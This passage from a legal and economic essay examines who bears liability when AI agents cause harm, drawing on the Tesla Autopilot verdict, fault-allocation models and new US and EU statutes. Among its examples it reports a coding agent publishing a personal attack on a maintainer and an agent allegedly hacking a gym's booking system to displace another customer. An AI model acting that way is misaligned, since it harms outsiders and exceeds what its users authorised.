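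In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It set compensatory damages at about $129 million, of which Tesla owed roughly $43 million. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* lists Tesla's portion as $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs, but the jury still assigned him a share, which Tesla did not have to cover. Under joint and several liability, the plaintiffs could have pursued Tesla for the full $129 million, less any credit for McGee's settlement. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

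According to the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), the plaintiffs argued that the car was defective because it lacked a limit on where drivers could use Autopilot, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. Developers of AI agents similarly have to decide where an agent may operate, whether to check that its supervisor is paying attention, and when it should stop by itself.

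In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee was the sole cause. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which supports Tesla, adds that he was overriding the car's safety features by pressing the accelerator, and that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash. It also warns that braking for hazards outside the lane can make a car stop for nothing and cause a different collision. This is a fair warning about hindsight, because anyone who knows how an accident happened can think of a feature that might have stopped it.

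The argument from industry custom is weaker. Judge Hand held in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) that a whole industry can fall short of reasonable care. Florida's product-defect rules differ from ordinary negligence and judge a product by what was known when it was made, but companies knew well before 2019 that people stop paying attention to automation that usually works.

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying that the trial evidence "more than supported" it (Carrier Management, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla in July 2026, as did several business groups, and the case remains pending, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026).

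The split of fault also matters to the punitive award. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that a jury that found the driver primarily responsible had no basis for punishing the manufacturer. Tesla also contends that Florida caps punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages awarded against the defendant, which would make the cap about $128 million. If the court instead counted the full $129 million in compensatory damages, the cap would be about $387 million and the award would fit under it.

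It also mattered who was hurt. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot involved a driver who had been drinking, and that the jury cleared Tesla. In *Benavides*, the victims were standing beside a parked car and had no fault that could reduce their recovery. If McGee had sued Tesla over his own injuries, and a jury had again put him at 67%, he would have recovered a third of his loss under pure comparative fault and nothing under either bar. The buyer in the purchasing example resembles McGee more than the people he hit, because it was supposed to supervise the system whose mistake it complains about.

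### What counts as fault at each level

A jury can compare fault only once it knows what a careful person would have done, which depends on the agent's autonomy level. At levels 1 and 2, the user directs the work or shares it, so fault looks like ordinary carelessness, such as typing the wrong quantity or accepting a draft unread. At level 3, the agent asks the user for advice. The user may be at fault for a thoughtless answer, or the developer for building an agent that never asks about pack sizes.

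At level 4, the approver may have clicked too fast, the employer may have made careful approval impossible, and the developer may have designed a prompt that hides the important number. At level 5, there is no approver to blame, so a court has to look at earlier decisions. The deployer may have picked an unsuitable agent, set no spending limit, or left the agent running after customers complained.

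In a mixed encounter, the employee's approval is recorded with a name and a time, while the seller's failure to install a check may have left no trace because nobody discussed it. A jury may find it easier to assign a large percentage of fault to the approval than to the missing check, and the more heavily supervised side would then do worse.

Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* quotes two law professors on how plaintiffs might prove fault. Ryan Calo thinks American courts are unlikely to hold AI developers strictly liable if the courts regard AI as socially useful, so plaintiffs would have to show carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Anat Lior argues that courts can sometimes infer fault from what happened, such as a self-driving car running a red light, without looking inside the model. Courts might similarly infer fault if an agent accepted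 an order ten times larger than any the customer had placed before.

### Yao's three kinds of interaction

An autonomy level describes an agent in general, but the same agent can follow instructions closely at one moment and depart from them the next. Yao therefore proposes classifying the harmful step itself. The scheme borrows from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who described how people act together by fitting their plans around each other's. Yao concedes that software does not plan with anyone in that full sense, but users often behave as if it did.

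- *Tool use.* The person controls each step. The ordinary rules on defective products and inadequate warnings apply.
- *Joint planning.* Either the person sets a goal and the agent picks the means, or the agent recommends something and the person carries it out. When the agent picks the means, as in the Davos case, Yao treats it like an independent contractor, whose client is generally not liable for methods the client did not control. When the person acts on the agent's advice, fault depends on whether the agent disclosed its sources and its uncertainty, and whether the person checked.
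- *Drift.* The agent starts pursuing something unconnected with the user's goal. Yao compares this to an employee's "frolic", a departure from the job so complete that the employer no longer answers for it. The user would drop out, and the developer would be strictly liable for a defective design.

To classify a case, a court would check the agent's log for a goal that a person had set, steps linking that goal to the harmful act, and permission for the act. It would also check whether the agent took a high-risk step, such as one that is irreversible or affects outsiders, without asking for confirmation.

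One incident can fall under several headings. In February 2026, a volunteer software maintainer reported that an autonomous coding agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its contribution. The person running the agent had told it to find bugs and blog about its work, which counts as joint planning. Yao thinks the attack moved towards drift, and that publishing it without review raises a question about the agent's design.

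Yao also proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard of care for developers. An agent should get confirmation before any high-risk action, show its sources and uncertainty, check periodically that its work still serves the user's goal, and keep records that nobody can alter undetected. A user who knowingly switches off the confirmations may bear more of the fault. But permission to "send replies autonomously" would not excuse a design that let an agent invent damaging claims about someone.

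The purchasing order is joint planning because the assistant's steps all served the firm's goal and an employee confirmed the purchase. If the screen presented the pack size as a fact, although it came from an outside catalogue that nobody had checked, some of the buyer's 40% should move to the assistant's developer. If the screen flagged the figure as unverified and the employee confirmed the purchase anyway, the buyer should keep its full 40%.

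Yao's comparison of AI agents to contractors is incomplete. A client is usually not liable for a contractor's mistake because the victim can sue the contractor, but nobody can sue an AI agent. Yao instead places liability on the developer or deployer, as the party that equipped the contractor with dangerous tools. That may be good policy, but it does not follow from the law on contractors.

The frolic rule could also be too generous to users. Someone who leaves an agent running after it has already drifted once has been careless, whatever the agent was pursuing at the time. Yao allows for this in the coding agent case, where the person's liability depends on how much autonomy they knowingly gave the agent and whether there were warning signs. A court that considers those facts is comparing fault as it ordinarily would, and the label "drift" adds little.

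Yao admits that nobody has tested the scheme against court decisions, and that users may get used to confirmations and stop reading them. The supervision experiments suggest that many will. The scheme also relies on logs that the most likely defendant controls. Electrek reports that in *Benavides*, the judge sanctioned Tesla after an independent researcher recovered crash data that the company had told the plaintiffs did not exist. Yao proposes that courts hold missing or selective records against whoever was responsible for keeping them. This works for one company's agent, but in a chain each company has only its own part of the record, and a gap in one company's log may hide another company's mistake.

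### Operational agency

*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) starts from a multi-agent example in which a user asks an agent called CreatorBot for a report on market trends. CreatorBot creates ScraperBots, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user never asked for copying, the developer built a general-purpose tool, and no one can sue the bots. Each person involved can say that the copying was too remote from anything they chose.

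Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts treat how the software operated as evidence about the people behind it. A court would use how strongly a system pursued a goal as a proxy for intent, its ability to predict consequences as a proxy for foresight, and its safety features as a proxy for the standard of care. The court would then draw a graph of the people, companies and agents involved, and use it to trace culpability and divide it among developers, companies that fine-tuned the model, deployers and users. Mukherjee and Chang call this a legal fiction and do not want to make AI systems legal persons.

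In the purchasing example, drawing the chain would help a jury see that the false pack size passed through two agents and that neither checked it against anything. The proxies are less convincing, because intent is irrelevant to a negligence claim and a model's ability to predict consequences does not show what its developer foresaw. A sales agent might be able to notice that 10,000 units is an odd order even if nobody at the developer had ever thought about pack sizes. If the developer left out a quantity check and the seller declined to add one, the graph would connect both companies to the loss but would not show whether the split should be 30 to 15 or 15 to 30.

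### The sold-out gym class

A 2026 incident in Australia would test all of these ideas. According to Axios, a man asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the gym's booking system and bumped another customer. No court appears to have ruled on it.

The customer who lost the place did nothing wrong, so comparative fault would not reduce that small claim. The gym could claim the cost of investigating and repairing its system, but the defendants would probably argue that the system was badly protected. Suppose the gym spent $10,000, and a jury applying American rules put 20% of the fault on its weak security. If the court treated the intrusion as an accident caused by carelessness, the gym would recover $8,000. Some states do not let a deliberate wrongdoer reduce damages by pointing to the victim's carelessness, so if a person deliberately hacked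 the gym, it might recover all $10,000.

The proxy for intent might matter here. An agent that breaks through a barrier to reach its goal looks more like a burglar than a clerk who misreads a number, and Mukherjee and Chang would count that as evidence of intent. But someone who asked for a place in a class did not intend a break-in by asking, and the developer may have trained the agent to avoid break-ins.

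The hack served the goal the user had set, so it was not drift under Yao's test. But the user had probably not authorised it, it harmed an outsider, and the agent apparently did it without asking. This points towards holding responsible whoever built or deployed the agent without a confirmation step. Lior likewise thinks that the leading AI developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, and that companies that host or deploy a model should share it if their choices contributed to the harm.

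The user's share would depend largely on what he typed. Asking an agent to watch for cancellations is harmless, but telling it to do whatever it takes to get him in, with approvals switched off, is careless, because he knew that the class was full and that someone else might have to lose a place.

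## Do liability rules make both sides careful when people and machines mix?

In the purchasing example, the buyer's $40 review was wasted once the seller ran its $2 check. Suppose a clearer approval screen cuts the review's cost to $5, and the review still catches 60% of errors. The expected cost of an order is then $45 with the review alone, $22 with the check alone and $15 with both. Since the cost is lowest when both firms take care, a good liability rule has to give each of them a reason to do so.

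### Four ways to allocate the loss

If the seller had to pay for every pack-size error, the buyer would gain nothing from its $5 review and would skip it. The seller would run its check, and each order would cost $22, $7 more than necessary. If the buyer had to bear every loss, the seller would have no reason to run its $2 check, and each order would cost $45.

A negligence rule can make both firms careful if the court sets the right standards. Suppose a seller that runs the check has taken due care and owes nothing. The seller will run it, because the check costs $2 an order and skipping it would expose the seller to $40 of expected liability even if the buyer reviewed every order. The buyer therefore expects no compensation. It reviews, because paying $5 for the review and facing an expected loss of $8 is better than facing an expected loss of $20 without it.

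Strict liability can achieve the same result if the seller is not liable whenever the buyer was careless. The buyer then spends $5 to keep its right to compensation, and the seller runs the check to reduce what it pays in compensation.

| Rule | Buyer's cost per order | Seller's cost per order | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The buyer bears every loss | $45 | $0 | $45 |
| The seller bears every loss | $0 | $22 | $22 |
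| Negligence with correct standards | $13 | $2 | $15 |
| Strict liability unless the buyer was careless | $5 | $10 | $15 |

Talley (2019), in *Automatorts*, a preliminary draft about self-driving cars, sets out the general argument. Let x be the care taken by the party that may cause harm, y the care taken by the possible victim, and a and b what each unit of that care costs. P(x, y) is the probability of an accident, which falls as either party takes more care, and H is the harm. The expected cost to society is

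P(x, y) × H + ax + by

Without liability, the injurer pays only for its own care (ax), so it takes none. Under strict liability, the victim pays only for its own care (by), so the victim takes none. Under negligence, an injurer that meets the standard of care no longer pays for the harm, and this sudden drop in costs makes meeting the standard worthwhile. The victim then bears the remaining harm and so has reason to reduce it. Talley finds that most forms of comparative fault work similarly.

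Of the two successful rules, negligence requires the court to set the right standard only for the seller, because the buyer bears the remaining loss and can decide how much care is worthwhile. Strict liability with a defence requires the court to know how carefully the buyer should have reviewed the order. This favours negligence in the purchasing example, because a court can establish whether the seller ran a check much more easily than whether an employee was paying attention.

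### When the machine's care lies in its design

Talley argues that a court should judge a self-driving car's design, because the car does not decide to be careful at the moment of danger. In his model, the manufacturer pays to make the car able to handle some fraction of all possible situations. The car avoids every accident within that range and does nothing to prevent accidents outside it. Real software has no such clear boundary, but the assumption makes the incentives easier to see.

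If people could tell which situations a self-driving car can handle, their best response would be to take no care in those situations and, in the rest, usually more care than they would around a human driver. A purchasing employee rarely knows which orders an AI sales agent can handle, so the employee has to choose one level of care for every order, which will be too high for some and too low for others.

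A machine that handles too few situations can be worse than a person. Suppose the expected cost of an order is $15 when people on both sides are careful and $45 when only the buyer is. If the seller's agent prevents all errors within its range and none outside it, it must handle more than two-thirds of orders to bring the expected cost below $15. This assumes that designing the agent costs nothing and that the buyer knows which orders need a review. Savings on the seller's wages might still justify a less capable agent.

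Talley also finds that a negligence rule for designs can fail even if the court sets the right standard. A better design lets other people spend less on care, but the manufacturer gets none of that saving, so paying damages may be cheaper for it than meeting the standard. Talley proposes increasing damages to reflect the victim's spending on care. If buyers spent $5 reviewing each order outside the agent's range, and one such order in 100 still went wrong, the damages for each error would rise by $500.

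### A model of mixed traffic

Di, Chen and Talley (2020), in *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles*, built a model in which people, a car manufacturer and a lawmaker all respond to one another. Let p be the adoption rate, meaning the share of cars that are fully automated. If cars meet at random, there are three kinds of encounter:

| Encounter | Probability | If p is 10% | If p is 50% |
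|---|---|---|---|
| Two human drivers | (1 − p)² | 81% | 25% |
| A human driver and an automated car | 2p(1 − p) | 18% | 50% |
| Two automated cars | p² | 1% | 25% |

Each side has a care level, c. For a driver it represents attentiveness, and for an automated car it represents the quality of the sensors. More care costs more, but makes a crash less likely and less severe. When a person and an automated car collide, the person's share of the loss is

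(σ<sub>H</sub> ÷ c<sub>H</sub>) ÷ (σ<sub>H</sub> ÷ c<sub>H</sub> + σ<sub>A</sub> ÷ c<sub>A</sub>)

The subscripts H and A stand for the human driver and the automated car, and σ is the standard of care the law sets for each. If the standards are equal and the car takes twice as much care as the driver, the driver bears two-thirds of the loss. If the law instead sets the driver's standard at twice the car's, the driver's share rises to 80%.

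Unlike in negligence law, a driver who meets the standard still pays a share under this formula. It therefore lacks the sudden drop in costs that motivates people in Talley's model, and the results describe liability that changes more gradually than the kind American courts apply.

In the game, the lawmaker first chooses how strict to be with people relative to cars, to minimise the combined cost of crashes and care. A single manufacturer then chooses one quality of sensor for all its cars, weighing the price against its share of crash losses. When two of its own cars collide, it bears the whole loss. Drivers choose last, knowing whether they face a person or a machine.

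Di and colleagues solved the model with illustrative numbers, first holding people and cars to equal standards. As adoption rises to about 70%, the manufacturer installs better sensors because more crashes involve its cars. People respond by taking less care around automated cars, though they remain just as careful around each other. Above 70%, the manufacturer spends slightly less on sensors and people become a little more careful again. The total crash rate still falls as adoption grows, so people's reduced care offsets only part of the safety gain.

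The result changes if the manufacturer cares mainly about the price of sensors. Its cars then drive less carefully than people do, drivers have to compensate, and adding automated cars makes the roads worse until adoption reaches about 40%. Separate lanes for automated cars can also raise the total crash rate above that of mixed traffic until adoption reaches about 60%, because the manufacturer buys cheaper sensors when its cars can't collide with human drivers.

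The best liability rule also depends on how common automated cars are. It is stricter with people when automated cars are rare, and stricter with the cars once they make up more than half of the traffic. It reduces the total cost only slightly compared with equal standards. A rule five times as strict with automated cars as with people has a clearer effect, because people then take little care however common the cars are.

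### Do people relax around safer machines?

Di and colleagues call people's lower care around safer cars *moral hazard*, economists' term for taking more risk when someone else bears part of the cost. But some of this reduction can be efficient, because in Talley's model a person's precautions are wasted effort when a machine can handle the situation alone. If the buyer stops reviewing orders because the seller runs a check, the change saves $28 an order when a review costs $40, but loses $7 when a review costs $5.

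Di and colleagues offer no field evidence that people really behave this way, so the effect is better treated as a plausible hypothesis than as a fact about drivers. They used driving records to set the model's crash rates, but those records do not show how much care people take around automated cars. Two earlier studies they cite for the effect, one on following distances and the other on pedestrians, also rely on game theory. In addition, they report a human crash rate of 0.08, but the figures they divide, 69 crashes and 8,295 incidents, give about 0.008.

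The hypothesis is more believable because programmers became less vigilant and the NTSB found complacency among Uber's test drivers. But those people were supervising a machine on their own side. A buyer dealing with somebody else's agent may be more suspicious, or may not know that the agent is software.

### Who should carry the loss that remains?

Even when both firms take care, each order in the $5 variant still carries an expected loss of $8. Negligence leaves that loss with the buyer, while strict liability with a defence puts it on the seller. The two rules produce the same care in the table, but they affect other decisions differently.

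Talley points out that negligence already governs human drivers, so a careful driver does not pay for harm that happens despite that care. If the owner of an automated car had to pay for such harm, people might avoid automated cars even when they were just as safe. Likewise, if a seller were strictly liable for its sales agent but only liable for negligence by its human clerks, the agent would cost it an extra $8 per order, and the seller might keep the clerks for that reason alone.

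One objection, already raised against the Hand formula, is that a party that does not bear the residual loss has little reason to limit the activity or look for better precautions. The legal economist Steven Shavell makes the same objection to fault rules in a future in which every car is automated. He adds that courts know too little to set good standards for every part of such a complex machine, for example whether its sensors should detect black ice.

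*On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shavell, 2019) shows that ordinary strict liability does not solve this problem when two cars damage each other. If a collision causes $25,000 of damage to each car, each owner bears $25,000 without liability. Under strict liability, each owner pays the other $25,000 and receives $25,000 in return, so each still bears $25,000. Making the manufacturers liable doesn't change this, because they pass the expected payments on to their customers, for example through a fee per mile. Each owner therefore acts as if the crash cost $25,000, although it costs society $50,000.

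In Shavell's example, a $1,000 safety feature would prevent 0.025 accidents on average. This saves society $1,250 but the owner only $625, so the owner does not buy it. Shavell would have each side bear its own damage and also pay the state an amount equal to the other side's. Each owner would then face the full $50,000 in damage from an accident and would buy the feature.

The purchasing example differs because the buyer usually suffers the whole loss. Making the seller compensate the buyer therefore gives the seller a reason to take care, but removes the buyer's. Under Shavell's remedy, the seller would pay the state $100,000 for each error and the buyer would receive nothing, so both would face the full loss. In the $5 variant, the buyer would then review and the seller would check, and no court would have to decide how much care either owed.

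But the two firms would together lose $200,000 over a $100,000 mistake, so they would have a strong reason to settle quietly instead of reporting it. Shavell's rule also depends on strangers making separate decisions. He acknowledges that people who planned together would spend too much on safety if each had to bear the full loss, which makes the rule a poor fit for regular trading partners.

The law could instead make the sales agent's developer bear the residual loss when the buyer and seller have both taken due care. Suppose the developer could halve the error rate for $1 an order. The total cost per order would fall from $15 to $12 ($8 for the three precautions and $4 of remaining loss). Under negligence, the buyer would benefit but has no contract with the developer, and the seller would gain nothing. If the developer bore the residual loss, it would have its own reason to spend the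 $1.

This rule has drawbacks too. A court would have to judge whether both firms had been careful, and a buyer sure of compensation would have no reason to do more than the minimum. If the seller bore the residual loss, it could also pay the developer for the improvement, but only if it could tell that the new version was better.

### When the user cannot see how reliable the AI is

De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, study what happens when only the developer knows how much it has invested in reliability. In their model, a user asks an AI system whether to take a profitable but risky step, such as building from a particular design. The system has sound information with probability r, in which case its recommendation is correct. Otherwise it "hallucinates" and does no better than a coin toss, so overall it is right with probability (1 + r) ÷ 2.

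When a recommendation is favourable, the user can pay to check it. The check sometimes detects a hallucination and never raises a false alarm. If the user goes ahead and the step turns out badly, it harms other people and the user's reputation.

In one of the paper's examples, the step earns the user 4 units, but 30% of the time conditions are bad and it causes 20 units of harm to others and 4 to the user's reputation. A check costs 0.2 units and catches 80% of hallucinations. A liable user ignores the system if r is below about 14%, checks its favourable recommendations if r is between 14% and 89%, and follows them without checking if r is higher. These are also the best choices for society. If the developer is liable instead, the user never checks and always follows a favourable recommendation.

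Under user liability, however, a developer that pays neither damages nor any other penalty for errors invests nothing in reliability. The user cannot see whether the developer has improved the system, so the user will not pay more for a better one. Developer liability encourages investment in reliability, but it can make the user careless.

Which problem matters more depends on how reliable the technology is. With the investment costs in the same illustration, user liability gives a better overall result if reliability starts between about 14% and 65%, and developer liability is better above that. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that the best rule may change as AI improves. The 65% crossover is specific to the numbers in this illustration. Larger losses or cheaper checks make human review worthwhile at higher levels of reliability, so a $5 review can be worth doing even if only one order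 in 1,000 contains an error.

A conditional rule would make the developer liable only if the user had checked the recommendation. This encourages users to check more, but they may do so only to shift liability to the developer. A court would also need proof that the user checked, and perhaps proof of what they found. An approval click is easy to record, but the experiments on supervision suggest it is weak evidence that anyone looked at the recommendation.

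Developers can also become less careful. In the model, when people get better at catching hallucinations, the developer can invest less than it should because someone else will probably catch its mistakes. Di and colleagues find a similar effect in road traffic, where safer conditions for human drivers lead the manufacturer to install cheaper sensors.

Sharing the loss is a compromise, because a larger share for the user encourages checking but reduces the developer's investment. In the $5 variant, a fixed split between buyer and seller would work well without any inquiry into fault. The review reduces the expected loss by $12 when the seller also checks, so a buyer who bears more than about 42% of any loss will pay $5 for it. The seller needs to bear only about 6% to make its $2 check worthwhile. An even split would therefore make both careful, but the buyer would skip the review if it cost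 more than $6.

If users could observe reliability, much of this conflict would disappear. De Chiara and colleagues find that user liability would then encourage both careful use and the right investment, because users would pay more for a more reliable system. A trustworthy published error rate could therefore partly replace developer liability. It would have to be measured on the task the system is used for, since a good average score might hide frequent mistakes about pack sizes.

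### What changes when the parties can make contracts

With commercial agents, as with cars, both parties need a reason to be careful, and a machine has to be judged by its design and settings. But drivers who collide are usually strangers, while a buyer and a seller can agree in advance how to divide the work and the loss. For example, the seller could agree to run the check and the buyer to review the order, with whichever firm skips its part bearing any loss that part would have prevented.

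A developer can also accept liability by contract to show confidence in its product. In 2023, Microsoft promised to protect paying customers sued by copyright owners over output from its AI software. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise can attract users and commit the company to investing in prevention. Other developers shift liability toward users with disclaimers that tell them to check the output.

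Contracts have limits. De Chiara and colleagues note that companies cannot contract out of some product liability rules, and that a promise to supervise is hard to enforce if nobody can verify the supervision.

A seller may profit when a customer orders too much, whereas a car's manufacturer does not profit when another driver makes a mistake. The models of traffic leave out this problem. If the order for 1,000 packs stands and the seller earns a 20% margin on the extra $100,000, it gains $20,000 from the error. At one error in 1,000 orders, that averages $20 an order, so a seller with no liability might leave out the check even if it were free. The fear of losing customers would restrain the seller, but less so in one-off sales.

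The traffic model also assumes that the manufacturer fixes the sensors before any driver reacts, but a seller of AI agents can change an agent's limits overnight, perhaps after noticing that certain customers approve everything. The model has no deployer between the manufacturer and the people on the road, although in agent chains the deployer often decides whether to turn a check on.

Moving from the seller-pays rule to one that makes both firms careful would save $7 on a single order between strangers, less than a few minutes of a lawyer's time would cost. A marketplace could write the terms once and apply them to every sale, as a card network does for payments.

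## Who answers when agents chose one another and no person picked the combination?

Companies can divide a loss by contract only if they know they will be dealing with each other, which is less likely when their agents choose which other agents to work with. Srinivasan (2026), writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog, describes systems in which an orchestrating agent hands subtasks to specialised agents, often built by other companies. OpenAI's Agents SDK, a kit for building agents, and Google's A2A protocol, a common format for messages between them, already support this.

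Suppose the seller in the purchasing example never picked the catalogue company. Its sales agent needed a pack size, searched a public directory of data agents and chose the catalogue agent because it was cheap and fast. It might choose a different one for the next order. The two companies have no contract beyond the directory's standard terms, and no employee at either knew their agents would interact. The catalogue agent gave the wrong pack size, and the buyer again lost $100,000.

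Lawyers disagree about how much liability changes when agents choose one another, and the answer depends on the legal doctrine. Srinivasan thinks that selecting agents while a task is under way breaks current law's assumptions that a person authorised a particular system to act and that a victim can identify its developer. Gabison and Xian write in a footnote that fixed and adaptive roles for agents raise the same liability considerations.

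### Employer-style liability

The usual test for vicarious liability is whether the employer had the right to control how the worker did the job. An employer pays when its delivery driver speeds and hits someone, although nobody authorised the speeding. Srinivasan overstates the requirement in saying that a principal must have authorised the agent's specific actions. Srinivasan also says that the chain of authority breaks when agents delegate across companies.

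Control is difficult in chains of agents. Gabison and Xian explain that courts distinguish employees from independent contractors by looking at the contract and the control exercised, and that a contractor's client is generally not vicariously liable. The catalogue company runs its own agent on its own data, and the seller can change neither, so the catalogue agent looks like a contractor. In a longer chain, the person who set the task has even more difficulty monitoring the agents at the far end.

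When a human agent appoints a subagent, the law holds the agent responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. A broker who brings in a second broker, for example, is liable for the second one's mistakes. But a software agent has no money to pay damages, so the rule is of little use unless a court applies it to the company that runs the agent.

Gabison and Xian rely on a rule, which Kolt also cites, that holds principals responsible for their own carelessness in choosing or supervising an agent. This rule can apply even if the principal doesn't control another company's software. They expect claims for careless choice to apply to a person's selection of the original agent, and claims for careless supervision to apply once that agent starts choosing others. Riskier tasks require more supervision, so an agent that draws up plans for a public library, selects the materials and orders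 them needs more than one that books a holiday.

Although no person picked the combination, the seller let its own agent choose the catalogue agent from anything in the directory, when it could have supplied a list of approved companies. Suppose vetting a data company costs $500 and the seller needs four of them for 5,000 orders, or 40 cents an order. If vetted companies get the pack size wrong once in 4,000 orders instead of once in 1,000, the expected loss falls from $100 an order to $25. Even with the seller's $2 check in place, the list would cut the remaining loss from $20 an order to $5, so a seller without a list would look careless under the Hand formula.

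The answer gets weaker further down the chain. A vetted catalogue agent may call a translation agent, which calls something else, and Srinivasan points out that a deployer may not know which agents acted on its behalf. The seller could forbid its suppliers to delegate further, but would have trouble finding out whether they complied. A consumer usually can't vet the agents, and may never have seen the setting that allows open-ended delegation. If the developer made that setting the default, the relevant choice is the developer's.

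### The component-parts rule

Under United States product liability law, a company that makes a component for another company's product is liable if the component itself was defective. It is also liable if it took a substantial part in integrating the component into the product and the integration made the product defective. Otherwise, the assembler is liable for how the parts work together. For example, a tyre company is liable if its tyre bursts because of bad rubber, but not if a sound tyre bursts because a carmaker fitted it to a car that was too heavy.

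Srinivasan argues that the rule assumes static parts that somebody chose in advance. A court would have to decide whether the orchestrating agent's developer "assembled" a product whose parts it never specified. The developer arguably did, because it designed how the agent chooses. If the agent ranks data companies by price and ignores their accuracy, a court can ask whether a safer and affordable ranking method existed, as it would for any other design. The argument is weaker if the developer supplied a general tool and the seller connected it to the directory. The seller then looks more like the assembler, though it may never have sold anyone the combined system.

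The catalogue agent's mistake is also hard to call a product defect, because its software may have worked properly and reported a wrong figure from its database. American courts have treated aeronautical charts as products but refused to do the same for the contents of a mushroom guide that made its readers ill. A pack size that another machine acts on immediately is arguably closer to the chart. Even so, product liability rarely covers purely financial losses like the buyer's.

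### Joint wrongdoing

A court could also treat the providers as joint wrongdoers. Gabison and Xian note that courts might divide liability according to each provider's contribution, but that courts dislike doing so because the contributions are hard to estimate. When courts can't separate the causes, they fall back on joint and several liability, which avoids a dispute between expert witnesses.

Srinivasan objects that the victim first has to show that a particular company's agent contributed to the harm. She thinks this is nearly impossible without a record of each hand-off.

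California's courts have sometimes relaxed that burden. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third, who could not prove whose shot had hit his eye. The court held both liable unless one could show the shot was not his. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient woke from an appendectomy with an injured shoulder, and the court called on the doctors and nurses who had been in charge of him to explain the injury. A buyer whose order passed through five companies' software overnight is in much the same position as that patient.

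The comparison is limited because both hunters had been careless and the hospital staff all owed the patient a duty of care. When a stranger's software happens to select a data company's agent, the company may not have been careless and may owe the buyer no duty.

Srinivasan is partly right, and so are Gabison and Xian. A deployer still has duties when agents are selected at run time, because ordinary negligence law covers a careless decision to let an agent choose freely. But run-time selection makes it harder to say who assembled the system and to prove what each company's agent contributed.

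### California: no defence of autonomy

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026 and reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2026), addresses part of this question. Any defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the system "autonomously caused the harm". The defendant may still present evidence on causation and foreseeability, and on the comparative fault of "any other person or entity".

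Those exceptions came late. The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025) records that the trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce accepted the bill's purpose but feared that courts would use it to exclude all evidence of how an AI system behaved. An amendment in September 2025 addressed most of that concern. The bill also changed less than its title might suggest. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025) notes that plaintiffs must still prove every element of their claim and that there was no known example of the defence succeeding.

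Srinivasan objects that AB 316 does not specify which company loses the defence when three companies' systems interact. Under the law's wording, each company loses it if the plaintiff alleges that its system caused the harm. But each can still blame the others. The seller cannot argue that its sales agent acted alone, but it can argue that the catalogue company supplied a false figure and that the buyer's employee approved the order. AB 316 does not set each company's share of liability or the order in which the companies must answer. It does at least direct attention to people and companies, so a seller that blames an unknown agent will probably have to find out who runs it.

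### Colorado: relative fault, for some claims

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026) sets a rule on relative fault between developers and deployers. The rule covers only discrimination claims about consequential decisions made from 1 January 2027 in areas such as hiring, lending and housing. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, describes the law as narrower than the earlier Colorado AI Act, which the state never implemented.

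A developer is liable under the new rule only if the deployer used the system in a way that the developer intended, documented, marketed or contracted for. The law also cancels contract terms that would make one company cover liability for the other's part in the discrimination, which limits how far developers and deployers can settle the split by contract. Both may still buy insurance.

The act's definition of "developer" creates a problem for chains of agents because it leaves out a company whose component became part of a covered system without the company's actual knowledge. Suppose an employer's hiring agent selects a personality-scoring agent at run time, and the scores discriminate against older applicants. If the scoring company did not know that anyone was using its agent for hiring, it is not a developer under the act. Fault is then divided between the employer and the hiring agent's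 developer, even though the scoring company's agent produced the biased scores. The scoring company might still be liable under other state law, which the act preserves, but this rule gives it a reason not to ask who its customers are.

The act does not create joint and several liability either. Colorado's general fault statute, in Public.Law's *C.R.S. Section 13-21-111.5*, reserves joint liability for people who "consciously conspire and deliberately pursue a common plan" to commit a wrong. Companies whose agents connected through a directory have no common plan. The statute also lets a defendant blame someone outside the lawsuit, using the best identification available if the name is unknown. Where the statute applies, a jury might assign 30% of the fault to a data company that nobody can find, and the victim would not recover that 30% of the damages.

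### The European Union: several liable producers

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The purchasing firm cannot recover under it because it compensates only individuals, for injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used for work. For the harms it covers, it is more favorable to people harmed by agent chains than either American statute. If two or more companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can hold them jointly and severally liable. A company can't reduce what it owes the victim by showing that an outsider contributed to the damage. If technical complexity makes a defect or its effects excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume them once the victim shows that they are likely.

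Suppose a household's AI agent picks another company's heating agent during a cold spell. The heating agent switches the boiler off, and the pipes burst, causing €20,000 of damage. If both developers are liable, the householder can collect the full €20,000 from either one, and the developers can then divide the cost between themselves.

The directive leaves open whether the heating agent is a *component* of the household agent. A component can be software merely connected to a product, but its maker is liable on that basis only if the product's manufacturer made, authorised or consented to the connection. Under the preamble, a manufacturer does not consent merely by making a connection technically possible or by failing to forbid it. A developer could rely on this if its customer had linked the two agents. The argument is much weaker when the developer's own agent found and connected to the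 other one. If a court decided there was no consent, the householder would have to treat the heating agent as a separate product and show that it was itself defective.

### When every agent met its specification

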